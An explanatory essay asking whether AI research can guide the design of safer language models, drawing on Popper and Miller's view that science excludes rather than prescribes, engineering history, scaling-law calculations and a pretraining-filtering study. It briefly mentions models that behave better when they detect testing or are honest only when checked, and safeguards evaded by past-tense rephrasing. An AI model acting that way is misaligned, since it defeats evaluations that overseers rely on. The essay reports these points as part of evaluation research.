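# Does the scientific study of AI systems tell us how to build safer ones, or only what is wrong with them?

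## How learned AI systems are built and studied

A learned AI system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data and rewards, not from rules its makers wrote. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are the best-known kind. Researchers have spent years documenting how these systems go wrong. Models state falsehoods, for instance, and some safeguards fail when a user rephrases a harmful request in the past tense. It is less clear whether this research also shows how to build better systems. The philosophers Karl Popper and David Miller argued that science can only rule designs out, not supply them.

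The builder of a language model chooses the data, the objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve) and the amount of computing power, runs the training, and then finds out what it produced. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." A bridge engineer, by contrast, chooses the parts that carry the load, knows what each one is for, and can work out before construction how much weight the deck will bear.

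Some people say that AI systems are "grown, not made". Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, has mixed feelings about the slogan, because people do know the task these systems train on, their underlying mechanics and, for open models, the data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, go further. Developers set the architecture (how the network's simple mathematical parts fit together), the data, the task and the learning rule, and they can record every number inside the network at every step. On this account, the whole process is visible but hard to understand because billions of numbers change together, each affecting the others, even though the learning rule fits on one line.

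### What the builder controls at each stage

That rule does most of its work in pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers first gather an enormous collection of writing, mostly from the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of what they don't want. The network then receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next word. The training program compares this guess with the word that really came next, measures the error, known as the loss, and shifts the strength of every connection in the network (the weights) slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller:

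θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ is all the weights together, L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. The computers repeat this update over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The builder chooses the mix of text, the size and shape of the network, the step size and the length of the run. The formula doesn't specify skills or habits such as arithmetic, French or honesty, but training tends to strengthen any that lower the loss.

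After pretraining, a model is erratic and poor at following instructions. Fine-tuning continues its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as well-written answers to users' questions or polite refusals of dangerous requests. The builder can read and edit every one of these examples, which is impossible with the pretraining text. This gives the builder finer control over what the model is trained on, but no direct control over what it learns.

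In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores its attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The builder controls the tasks and the scoring instead of supplying the answers. For mathematics or programming, the scorer can be a program that checks the answer. For qualities such as helpfulness, developers usually ask people to compare outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that scoring based on human preferences relies on raters recognising good work and on the reward model representing their preferences faithfully. If either assumption fails, training strengthens the wrong behaviour.

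Developers call the last two stages post-training, and they typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. The interpretability researcher Tom McGrath has complained that this is guess-and-check.

A model generalises well when it behaves well in situations unlike those it trained on. Builders can't list these situations in advance, so nearly all of a model's usefulness depends on generalisation, and so does much of the risk. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, written by safety researchers at the company that makes Claude, notes that leading models generally behave benignly even on unusual prompts. It hypothesises that they have adopted the persona of a helpful assistant, which brings good default behaviour with it. Generalisation can also go wrong in unexpected ways. Bengio and colleagues describe a study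 in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm and empathetic. This training also made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

### Three ways to study the result

If a chatbot tends to agree with users who have a fact wrong, researchers could study this by testing its behaviour, varying its training or examining its internal workings. Each method would produce a quite different kind of finding.

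A behavioural test measures a model's outputs. For example, researchers might write 1,000 conversations in which the user makes a mistake and count how often the chatbot goes along with it. The result is a rate for that version of the model on those inputs. Red-teaming is a looser variant in which people or programs act as attackers and search for inputs that make the model misbehave.

Such a test reveals little if the model has trained on the answers. Developers therefore rely on held-out tests, which they keep out of the training data so that the tests can still reveal failures. This is difficult when the training text comes from the whole web, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even a single copy of a test in the pretraining data can inflate the score. A test can also become less informative without leaking. If developers keep adjusting the training until the score looks good,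 and release the version that passed, the score partly reflects how many times they tried.

Testing a model by its answers has deeper limits. Two models can give identical answers through very different computations, one sound and the other a shortcut that happens to work on the test questions. A model may also detect signs that it is being tested and behave better for that reason. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that some of the safety claims developers publish about their models concern training procedures or internal safeguards, which nobody can check by querying the finished product.

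To find out why the chatbot agrees so readily, researchers have to train several models that differ in one respect, such as the mix of text or the way raters scored the answers, and compare the results. The comparison shows that changing this ingredient changed the models' behaviour, but only for models of that size and kind. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which calls for more work of this sort, cites an experiment in which the mix of simple and complex grammar in the training text determined whether models learned the hierarchical rules of grammar or only surface shortcuts. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports more than 200 controlled comparisons on pretraining alone.

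This is the closest of the three kinds of evidence to what a builder wants, but it is expensive. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so hardly anyone can train two just to compare them. Researchers mostly use smaller models, which leaves open whether their findings hold at full size. Chance can also affect the results, because models that differ only in their random starting weights can behave differently after training.

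Developers need to know which ingredients will produce the outcome they want, but even a solid finding only establishes what outcome a given ingredient produces. Biderman and colleagues give a seemingly simple example, in which developers want the share of women in an image generator's pictures of each profession to match the actual share in the United States. Using the same share in the training pictures doesn't work, and as of June 2026 the researchers knew of no training method that hits the target.

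Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, as opposed to its outputs. One of its simplest tools is the probe, a small classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is false, from the model's internal activity. If a probe on the agreeable chatbot still registered the user's claim as false when the chatbot endorsed it, ignorance would be an unlikely explanation for the endorsement. But a probe on its own shows only a correlation, because the model may not use the information the probe detects. To make a causal claim, researchers have to intervene by deleting or altering the internal pattern and checking whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that includes such interventions.

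Interpretability is attractive for safety because outputs alone don't show whether a model behaves well "for the right reason", as Anthropic puts it. A model that is honest only when it expects someone to check would pass many behavioural tests. But interpretability findings usually describe one finished model. Biderman and colleagues object that researchers mostly study what computations a model performs and seldom study why training produced them, which is the part a builder could act on. Simon and colleagues see a division of labour, comparing the study of training to physics, interpretability to biology and the study of behaviour to psychology, and they expect AI research to need all three.

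### Why finding a fault is easier than preventing one

A single bad output proves that a model has a fault, though the fault may be rare or trivial. A model that has given dangerous medical advice once is capable of giving it, no matter how many good answers follow. To prove that the fault is absent, a tester would have to try every input, and there are more possible paragraphs of English than anyone could try.

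Testers need many random inputs to detect a rare fault. If a fault appears on a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that m randomly drawn inputs all look fine is (1 − ε)^m. For a fault that strikes once in 10,000 inputs, 1,000 tests will come back clean about 90 per cent of the time, so a clean result is almost no evidence against a fault that rare. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives ln(1/η)/ε as the approximate number of inputs testers need to see at least one failure with probability 1 − η. For a 95 per cent chance of catching the one-in-10,000 fault, that comes to roughly 30,000. If 30,000 tests all come back clean, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 10,000, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail up to about 10,000 times a day.

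All this assumes that the test inputs resemble the inputs the model will meet in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. Someone who lives in a snowy region may drive in snow on almost every trip, so the low failure rate measured in testing doesn't apply to them. Red-teaming improves the odds of finding a fault, because attackers search where they expect trouble. But if they find nothing, there is no comparable formula for what can be concluded, and Bengio and colleagues warn against concluding that the risk is low, particularly if the red team had limited access or resources.

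Neither bridge engineers nor AI developers can test every case in advance. Engineers can use the known strength of steel and the laws of statics to calculate how a bridge will behave under loads that nobody has tried, but developers have no comparable theory for language models. Dung and Mai argue that mathematical proofs of safety are hard to obtain because neural networks are highly non-linear statistical models, often of processes as chaotic as human behaviour.

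Proving that a model has a fault also doesn't show developers how to remove it. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 answered prompts such as "CEO" with mostly white men, the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. Testing had correctly identified the biased output, but the fix changed only that output. The pictures became more varied, while the bias in the model remained. Biderman and colleagues call this general habit "fix it in post", after the film-making shortcut.

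### Design principles or trial and error

Researchers disagree about how much guidance developers already have. Developers use measured regularities to divide up a computing budget, and theory lets them tune settings such as the step size on a small model and reuse them on a large one. Simon and colleagues, who are among the optimists, expect a full "mechanics" of learning to follow, which would help developers choose data and improve safety as well as save money.

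Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, gave the pessimistic view its well-known slogan when he charged that machine learning had become a form of alchemy. Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* (2018) reported his complaint that researchers didn't know why some algorithms work and others don't, and had no rigorous criteria for choosing one architecture over another. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) still describes language model development as a discipline of engineering heuristics. Builders also disagree about where improvement comes from. Raffel's *The Five Camps of Language Model Development* sorts them by what they think matters most. One camp credits cleaner pretraining data, another post-training, and another the engineering that makes larger runs possible.

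Simon and colleagues concede that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. Many practitioners think that large experiments and after-the-fact fixes are enough as long as the systems keep improving. Biderman and colleagues answer that without predictive theory nobody can anticipate failures, and that success at one scale offers limited guidance at the next. They would measure progress first by whether researchers can predict a property of a model before its training ends, then by whether they can intervene when a run is heading toward a bad result, and finally by whether they can choose a property in advance and design training that reliably produces it. So far, researchers routinely predict only the loss. Biderman and colleagues also appeal to the history of flight, which doesn't entirely support their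 case. The Wright brothers worked from tables of lift and drag that they had measured in a wind tunnel, and a full theory of why wings work came later.

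## The argument that science rules designs out and technology invents them

Lord Kelvin and Lord Rayleigh made significant contributions to the physics of fluids, but neither believed that a machine heavier than air could fly. The Wright brothers, who made bicycles for a living, built one that flew. David Miller uses episodes like this to argue that scientific knowledge doesn't supply designs, even to people who have a great deal of it. On his account, designs come from imagination, and scientific theories become useful afterwards, for working out which designs will fail.

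The idea goes back to Miller's teacher, Karl Popper. In the second part of *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944), Popper wrote that we can express every natural law as a claim that something cannot happen, like the proverb "You can't carry water in a sieve". The law of conservation of energy becomes "You cannot build a perpetual motion machine", and the law of entropy becomes the claim that you cannot build a machine that is 100 per cent efficient. Popper called this the "technological form" of a law, because it makes the law's practical importance obvious. An inventor who knows that energy is conserved won't try to build a perpetual motion machine, but still has to work out how to build an engine that works.

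In *Putting Science to Work*, a lecture to engineers in Bogotá, Miller (2007) complains that nobody has appreciated how far-reaching this is, including Popper, who kept describing theories as a "basis for action". Miller's slogan is that science "does not prescribe, but it proscribes". The journal version (Miller, 2023) makes the same argument with more examples.

### Why a law doesn't lead back to a design

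Miller starts from the logical form of a scientific law. Most laws, however complicated, come down to a statement of this kind:

∀y (Ay → Cy)

The formula means that if A is true of something, C is true of it too. A usually describes a cause and C its effect. Miller's deliberately silly example is "All asses are curmudgeonly". Somebody who wants a curmudgeonly animal can use this law by getting an ass. The law doesn't help somebody who wants an ass, because many other creatures, including mules, are also curmudgeonly.

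Given such a law and A, one can validly infer C. Given the law and the absence of C, one can infer the absence of A (modus tollens). Inferring A from C is a fallacy, since something else may have produced C.

A designer starts with C, the result they want, such as a bridge that carries 40-tonne lorries or a chatbot that admits its mistakes, and needs to find an A that will produce it. Miller compares this to having a tune in your head and wanting its title. A catalogue arranged by title is nearly useless for that.

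He sees only two ways forward. One is to guess. The other is to list everything that follows from current theory until the list includes a statement of the form "if A, then C" where A is something someone can do. The list would never end, and most of it would be useless. For example, a theory that rules out perpetual motion machines also implies that all perpetual motion machines are honest chatbots, because logicians count "if A, then C" as true whenever nothing satisfies A.

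Theory becomes useful once there is a guess. Suppose an engineer proposes a particular beam for the bridge, and mechanics implies that it will buckle under 30 tonnes. The engineer can drop the proposal without building anything. Miller warns that if A fails to achieve C, this doesn't show that avoiding A will achieve C. If a steel beam is too weak, it doesn't follow that the engineer should try a bridge without steel.

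Mechanics can also imply that the beam will hold, which seems to give the engineer a positive reason to build it. Miller follows Popper in denying that theories justify anything, and says that the most they can show about a solution is that "we could have done worse". This is hard to reconcile with what engineers do, since people drive over bridges because of a prediction that they will stand up. But the objection doesn't refute his main claim, because mechanics can predict whether a beam will hold without being the source of its design.

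### Beer, colds and atomic power

No chemistry textbook contains a law of the form "If you do A, you will make beer". Miller chose this example because brewing is so plainly chemical. Brewers found methods that worked and turned them into recipes. Someone who follows a recipe applies the laws of chemistry only in the sense of not breaking them.

Vaccines are a better test than beer, which people brewed before there was any chemistry to use. Researchers sequenced the whole genome of HIV within a few years of identifying the virus in the 1980s, and worked out what each of its proteins does, but a quarter of a century later there was still no effective vaccine. The smallpox vaccine came from people who knew nothing about the virus's DNA or proteins. Miller also describes a 19th-century mechanical model in the Kyoto University Museum that turns steady rotation into a slow movement along a track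 and a fast return. Classical mechanics explains it completely, but when he asked several engineers how they would design it, only one gave an adequate answer. This is a small sample, and they had to answer on the spot, but all of them knew the relevant mechanics.

Ruling out treatments can be useful even before anyone has one that works. For example, microbiologists found that viruses cause the common cold, which suggests that antibiotics won't cure it, because antibiotics act on bacteria. That finding rules out a whole class of treatments, though it doesn't point to a cure.

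Miller's most striking case is atomic power. Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy explained radioactivity in 1902, and Rutherford proposed the nuclear theory of the atom about a decade later. He knew how much energy the nucleus could hold, yet in 1933 he said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". At least one historian doubts that he was as sceptical as that sounds. Atomic theory suggested that there was a vast store of energy but didn't show how to release it. Miller calls such suggestions "hints, not blueprints", and notes that myths and dreams can also supply hints.

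The example is less clear-cut than he makes it. Florez, García-Duque and Osorio point out in *Is technology (still) applied science?* that the Manhattan Project began only after the discovery of nuclear fission. In fission, a neutron splits a nucleus, which releases more neutrons that can split more nuclei. Nobody knew this in 1933, so Rutherford's mistake may show only that the physics was incomplete. The scientific discovery that filled the gap came very close to being a method, though it was still some way short of a bomb or a power station. In 1940, after fission had been discovered, a British group under the Nobel laureate George Thomson advised the government that the project was "probably a wild goose chase".

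The transistor is similar. The philosopher Henryk Skolimowski cited it as an example of technology preceding science, but Florez and colleagues reply that Alan Wilson had worked out a quantum theory of semiconductors in 1931, some 16 years before the first transistor. That theory plainly helped, but only as a hint, because a theory of how electrons move through a crystal doesn't contain a design for an amplifier.

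### The pendulum exception

Miller admits one kind of law that does lead from the effect back to the cause. The period t of a simple pendulum, the time it takes to swing across and back, depends on its length l and on the strength of gravity g:

t = 2π√(l/g)

Suppose a clockmaker wants a period of two seconds. Dividing both sides by 2π, squaring them and multiplying by g gives

l = gt²/4π²

With g = 9.81 metres per second squared and t = 2 seconds, the length is 9.81 × 4 / 39.48, or about 0.994 metres. The clockmaker has calculated the design from the desired result, without guessing.

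A clockmaker can use the pendulum formula to get a wanted period because each period corresponds to exactly one length, and the clockmaker can set the length directly. Miller points out that the formula is much less useful for getting a pendulum of a certain length, since there is no obvious way to set the period first and let the length follow. Other laws, such as the gas law pv = RT, don't give a single answer. A wanted temperature T fixes only the product of pressure and volume, so the engineer must choose one before calculating the other.

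The formula is also an approximation that assumes a small swing. A pendulum that swings 30 degrees to each side takes about 1.7 per cent longer than the formula predicts, enough to make a clock lose around 25 minutes a day. Anyone who calculates a design from a law has to know where the law stops holding. The closest thing in AI to the pendulum formula is a scaling law, a measured relationship between a model's loss and the resources used to train it.

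Miller regards such laws as unusual, but his argument overlooks search and so makes them look rarer than they are. An engineer who can predict how far a beam of any thickness will bend can try 10 centimetres on a computer, then 20, then 15, until the bend is small enough. Each prediction runs from cause to effect, but a series of them finds a cause that produces the desired effect. Phone apps do the same for the person humming a tune by comparing it with a huge number of stored recordings. This is practical because the candidates are already on a list and each comparison takes little computation. Miller is right that nobody could search through every consequence of physics, but an engineer choosing a beam has far fewer possibilities to search.

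Somebody still has to think of using a beam before mechanics can be applied to it. The engineer Henry Petroski, whom Miller quotes with approval, says the same of bridges, where there is nothing to analyse until someone has proposed an arrangement of parts. Poser (1998), in *On Structural Differences Between Science and Engineering*, thinks inspiration matters less, because engineering schools teach step-by-step methods for combining known means into new solutions, and most engineers can manage with these. But the methods are heuristics, and they can fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, nobody yet has a comprehensive theory of how to reason from ends to means, which would have to cover finding the means as well as choosing between them.

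### From laws to rules

The philosopher and physicist Mario Bunge thought science contributes more than this. His *Technology as Applied Science* (1966) asked how technological rules relate to scientific laws, and Kornwachs's *A Formal Theory of Technology?* sets out the answer in steps. For example, one law is that if a person with a headache takes aspirin, the headache eases. This can be restated as a claim about what people can do, "taking aspirin relieves headaches", which is still a description. If someone wants the headache gone and has some aspirin, the description leads to a rule, "to relieve a headache, take aspirin".

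Bunge held that a law is true or false, whereas a rule based on it is effective or ineffective. People can find out whether a rule is effective on a given occasion only by following it and seeing whether they get the result. A true law doesn't guarantee that the rule will work, and a rule can work even if the theory behind it is false. Bunge's example was telescope making, which relies heavily on geometrical optics. That theory treats light as travelling in straight lines, which is false but accurate enough for making telescopes.

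Bunge and Miller disagree less than they seem to. Bunge's step from law to rule requires a law that connects something people can do to a result they want. Miller agrees that anyone who has such a law has solved the problem in principle, but adds that having one takes unusual luck. Bunge explains why some rules deserve more trust than others, while Miller asks how anyone finds them. Both questions matter to builders. A rule with no law behind it may work well, but builders can criticise it only by seeing whether it works, and they have little warning of when it will stop working.

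Bunge also accounts for side effects in *Towards a Technoethics*, where he rewrites the law as "If M then G and S", with M as the means, G the goal and S the side effects. For example, when researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm, the models also became less accurate. The training achieved its goal, but a rule that mentioned only the goal would have been misleading.

### Science about things that people have made

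Both philosophers tend to picture science as a finished set of natural laws that others then apply. Boon (2004), in *How Science is applied in Technology*, argues that this leaves out most of the research that engineers rely on. Boon, a philosopher who had worked as a chemical engineer, describes the engineering sciences as the study of physical phenomena inside artefacts, such as the cycle of heating and cooling in an engine. This is knowledge of how something behaves, as in physics, but that thing exists only because people built it.

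Her main example is Ludwig Prandtl's work on liquid flowing around a sphere. Two sets of equations for moving fluids already existed. The Navier–Stokes equations include friction within the fluid and are very hard to solve. The Euler equation leaves friction out, which makes it simpler but inaccurate near a solid surface. Prandtl used Navier–Stokes in the boundary layer, a thin layer next to the surface where friction matters, and Euler further out. He then joined the two descriptions by requiring that mass and momentum be conserved.

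Boon distinguishes three kinds of model in work like this. A diagrammatic model gives the causal picture, here the division of the flow into two regions. A "nomo-mathematical" model describes the behaviour in equations, and an experimental model lets researchers check both. Prandtl didn't get this division from the equations. Following the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, Boon holds that scientific theories contain no rules for simplifying them to fit a real case.

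Prandtl's boundary layer is hard to fit into a neat division of labour in which technology invents and science criticises, because it was both an invention and a piece of science. It gave designers positive knowledge about where friction acts on a body in a fluid, not just a list of things to avoid. But it wasn't a design. Radder (2019), in *Science, Technology, and the Science-Technology Relationship*, remarks that a model of the boundary layer, even together with the concepts of lift and circulation, isn't enough to design and manufacture a real aeroplane.

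Metal fatigue is a harder case for Miller. In the early 1800s, engineers noticed that parts of bridges and railways cracked after repeated loading. August Wöhler began testing this systematically in about 1860. In 1910, O. H. Basquin used Wöhler's data to propose a formula relating the stress on a part to the number of times it can bear that stress before it breaks. An engineer who wants an axle to last for ten million turns can use such a formula to find the highest stress to allow. This is the same kind of calculation as the pendulum one, and its formula came from breaking pieces of metal. Florez and colleagues describe how several de Havilland Comets, the first passenger jets, broke up in the air in the 1950s because designers had not accounted for fatigue. The stresses on the fuselage were below the usual elastic limit, but repeated flights had cracked it.

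The study of fatigue gave engineers both a reason to reject certain designs and a way to calculate acceptable ones. AI research is more like the study of fatigue than like atomic theory, because a language model is an artefact, and researchers who study one are measuring phenomena that exist only because somebody trained it.

### Whether anything could count against the thesis

Miller's reply to cases like fatigue is the weakest part of his argument. He says that most people called scientists today are "disguised technologists or engineers". If a newspaper reports that scientists have made an advance in treating cancer, he is sure that the advance is really a technological invention. But if every discovery counts as technology as soon as it proves useful, no discovery can show that science does more than rule things out. Popper thought that the more a statement forbids, the more informative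 it is about the world, and Miller's thesis would be uninformative by that standard because it would forbid no discovery.

His opponents do the same thing. As Radder notes, critics of the view that technology is applied science cite steam engines and mechanical clocks, which owed little to theory. A defender of Bunge can reply that these were crafts and not technology, which makes the view true by definition. Florez and colleagues defend the view differently, arguing that a designer who doesn't know the relevant laws is still applying science, because a good designer grasps them intuitively. It's hard to see what invention this would exclude. Miller responds well to a related idea, that birds and Boeing 747s obey the same principles of aeronautics, by pointing out that stones obey them too.

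It is better to classify statements than people or professions. For any successful design, one can write down what people knew before it existed, whatever their profession, and ask whether the design can be deduced or calculated from that knowledge.

Miller's thesis then has two parts. The first is a point of logic, that A doesn't follow from C and "if A, then C". This is certainly true, and no example could count for or against it. The second is a claim about the world, that people seldom have a law they can solve for the design they want, and it could be false. Miller supports it with well-chosen examples rather than a count of cases, and its truth probably varies between fields. It looks right for vaccines and much less right for axles. Whether it holds for AI is an open question that evidence can settle.

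### When the goal is to avoid something

Much of AI safety is about preventing certain outcomes. This seems to suit Miller's account, because if science shows builders what not to do, and not doing it is enough, then they need no further instruction. Bunge (1999), in *Ethics and Praxiology as Technologies*, claims that every applicable law supports two rules, one for reaching a goal and one for avoiding an effect. If the law is "if A, then H", where H is some harm, the second rule would be "to avoid H, don't do A".

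That doesn't follow. Smoking in bed causes fires, but a house where nobody smokes can burn down because of bad wiring. Leaving out A guarantees the absence of H only if H requires A:

H → A, or equivalently, not-A → not-H

This law differs from "if A, then H" and needs its own evidence. Bunge's own example shows the problem. He supposes that the crime rate c is a linear function of the unemployment rate u, c = a + bu. Even if the relationship is causal and b is positive, eliminating unemployment reduces crime only to a, which need not be zero.

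Partly reducing a harm may be well worth doing. But a builder who wants to prevent it altogether has to know that it can't happen any other way, and new ways can appear. Miller mentions laws about necessary conditions but sets them aside as untypical. One of his examples is that conception used to require sexual intercourse. That changed when somebody invented artificial insemination.

An experiment on pretraining data shows how this works in AI. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to keep open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, from acquiring knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers usually try to suppress such knowledge after pretraining, but a modest amount of further fine-tuning tends to bring it back. The researchers instead filtered text about hazardous topics out of the pretraining data and trained several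 models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights.

The filtered models did much worse on tests that stand in for hazardous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Neither result was obvious beforehand, because a model might have pieced the knowledge together from harmless biology, or the filter might have damaged its other abilities. The loss of hazardous knowledge also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. This was more than ten times the resistance of existing methods applied after pretraining.

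But the filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt, for instance because a search tool had supplied it. Training on the text that was filtered out seems close to necessary for a model to recall dangerous facts from memory, at least for models of this size and within the amount of fine-tuning tested, though it isn't necessary for a model to help somebody who already has the facts. This is why O'Brien and colleagues recommend filtering as one layer of defence among several.

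### Four kinds of guidance

A finding can therefore help a builder in four ways. As before, C is the outcome the builder wants and A is something the builder can do.

| Kind of guidance | What the finding gives the builder | What the builder still needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Doing A will not give C | A design that does give C | Antibiotics won't cure a cold |
| Hint | A reason to try some design, which the finding suggests but doesn't imply | The design itself, and a test of it | The nucleus holds a great deal of energy |
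| Tested rule | Doing A in stated conditions produces C, as people have established by trying it | Evidence that it works in other conditions | A recipe for beer |
| Invertible law | A regularity from which to calculate the A that produces a wanted C | Evidence that the regularity holds at the calculated value | The length of a pendulum |

A tested rule and an invertible law can both rest entirely on experiment, as the fatigue curve does, but an invertible law also covers cases that nobody has tried. A recipe makes a beer that somebody has already made, while the pendulum formula gives a length for any period. Patterning is a recent attempt to find an invertible law for AI models, by calculating what training data would give a model the internal structure its builders want.

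Hints are the hardest to assess because almost anything, even a dream, can suggest an idea. A finding therefore doesn't deserve much credit just for coming before a design. It deserves more if it narrowed the search, so that someone who knew about it would have tried the successful design much sooner than someone who didn't. Inventors' own accounts of this call for some caution because, as Miller observes, people forget the mistakes they made on the way to a success and then confuse the explanation of why it works with the story of how they found it.

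The same result can also belong in different rows depending on the builder's goal. The filtering experiment provides a tested rule for building a model that doesn't know certain facts. If the builder wants a model that can't use those facts even when a user supplies them, the experiment provides an exclusion, because filtering the pretraining data won't be enough.

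## Scaling laws: calculating a training run from a measured regularity

A company with a fixed number of chips for a fixed number of weeks can do only so much computation, and it has to decide how large a model to train. A larger model learns more from each token but takes more computation to process each one, so the company can train it on less text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers can usually train a model of the largest size only once. But they can train small models first and use the results to calculate how large the final model should be.

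The tool for this calculation is a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it trains on. Researchers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the final loss of each, and look for the curve that comes closest to all the points. They then extend the curve to sizes that nobody has trained. Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another word for weights) and fitted this formula:

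L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since a writer could nearly always have chosen a different next word. The second term is the loss added by using a finite model, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The researchers chose this form on theoretical grounds, but the five constants E, A, B, α and β come entirely from the measurements.

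### Solving for the best model

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. The total computation C is therefore

C ≈ 6ND

Once C is fixed, choosing N also settles D, which is C/6N. Putting this into the formula for the loss gives

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The lowest loss is where the slope is zero:

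−αA/N^(α+1) + βB(6/C)^β N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, one per cent more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as one per cent more tokens, so there is nothing to gain by moving computation from one to the other. Solving for N and D gives

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, both exponents on C/6 are one half. A company with 100 times the computation should then use √100 = 10 times the parameters and 10 times the tokens. This uses the whole budget, because 6 × 10N × 10D = 100 × 6ND.

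*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives constants for a collection of web text called C4, roughly E = 1.87, A = 521 and B = 1,488, with α and β both 0.353. DeepMind used 5.76 × 10^23 operations to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With these constants, the optimal model for the same number of operations has 70 billion parameters and trains on 1.37 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter. By this formula, Gopher's limited size added 0.05 to its loss and its limited training data added 0.13. At the optimum each adds 0.08, so the total penalty falls from 0.18 to 0.16.

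### Two laws and two prescriptions

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published a scaling law that led to a very different recommendation. They concluded that a company with 10 times the computation should make its model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. For 100 times the computation, that comes to about 30 times the parameters and 3 times the tokens.

Many developers built models of roughly this kind. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. By early 2022, the largest model of its type had 530 billion parameters but trained on only 270 billion tokens. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM used fewer than two tokens per parameter, close to the optimal ratio under Kaplan's law.

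Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the learning rate, or step size. Developers usually begin a run with large steps and shrink them on a schedule, which lowers the loss further. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for all its models and estimated the results of shorter runs from losses partway through. The steps were still large then, so the losses were higher than a short run with its own schedule would have reached. The error was greatest for the shortest runs, which matter most at small budgets, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with computation than it does. Kaplan's team also worked mostly with much smaller models, many below 100 million parameters, and the relationship bends slightly at larger sizes.

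Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size for a given compute budget in three ways. In one, they fixed nine budgets and trained models of different sizes at each, adjusting the number of tokens to use up the budget. At each budget, the loss plotted against model size formed a valley, with the best size at the bottom. They drew a line through the nine best sizes and extended it to Gopher's budget, which was about 190 times the largest of the nine.

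They tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about as much computation as training Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly and Gopher answered 60.0 per cent. Chinchilla also needed much less computation to run, because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

The comparison covered only one pair of large models and wasn't perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla used a slightly different version of the learning rule and a different way of splitting text into tokens. The result shows that Gopher was much too large for its budget, but not that 70 billion parameters was exactly right. Near the minimum, loss changes little with model size. With the C4 constants, a model of 40 billion parameters at the same budget would have a loss only 0.003 higher.

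However, the error in Kaplan's law was large enough to waste a lot of computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that switching to Hoffmann's law was equivalent to having 1.75 times as much computation for models the size of GPT-2, and 4 times as much for models the size of PaLM. Builders can calculate a training run from a mistaken law as easily as from a correct one, and the calculation doesn't show them that the law is wrong.

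### The 2024 correction

Hoffmann's own paper contained a smaller error. Two of its three methods agreed that parameters and tokens should grow at almost the same rate. The third, which fitted the full formula, found that tokens should grow slightly faster and put the best model for Gopher's budget at only 40 billion parameters. Its margin of error was also implausibly small. It put the exponent of C that gives the best model size between 0.454 and 0.455, while the valley method's range was about 70 times wider.

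DeepMind never released the measurements behind this fit, so Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of them from a published graph. Their paper, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), showed that Hoffmann's third result was inconsistent with the data and with the other two methods, and that a correct fit of the full formula agreed with those methods. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds that rounding had made the published constants less accurate.

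The mistake did not harm Chinchilla, because DeepMind had chosen a size at the top of its estimated range for practical reasons. But anyone who put the published constants into the formula would have trained a model that was too small. The three methods gave inconsistent results, but two years passed after publication before somebody checked the data.

### How builders use and revise the laws now

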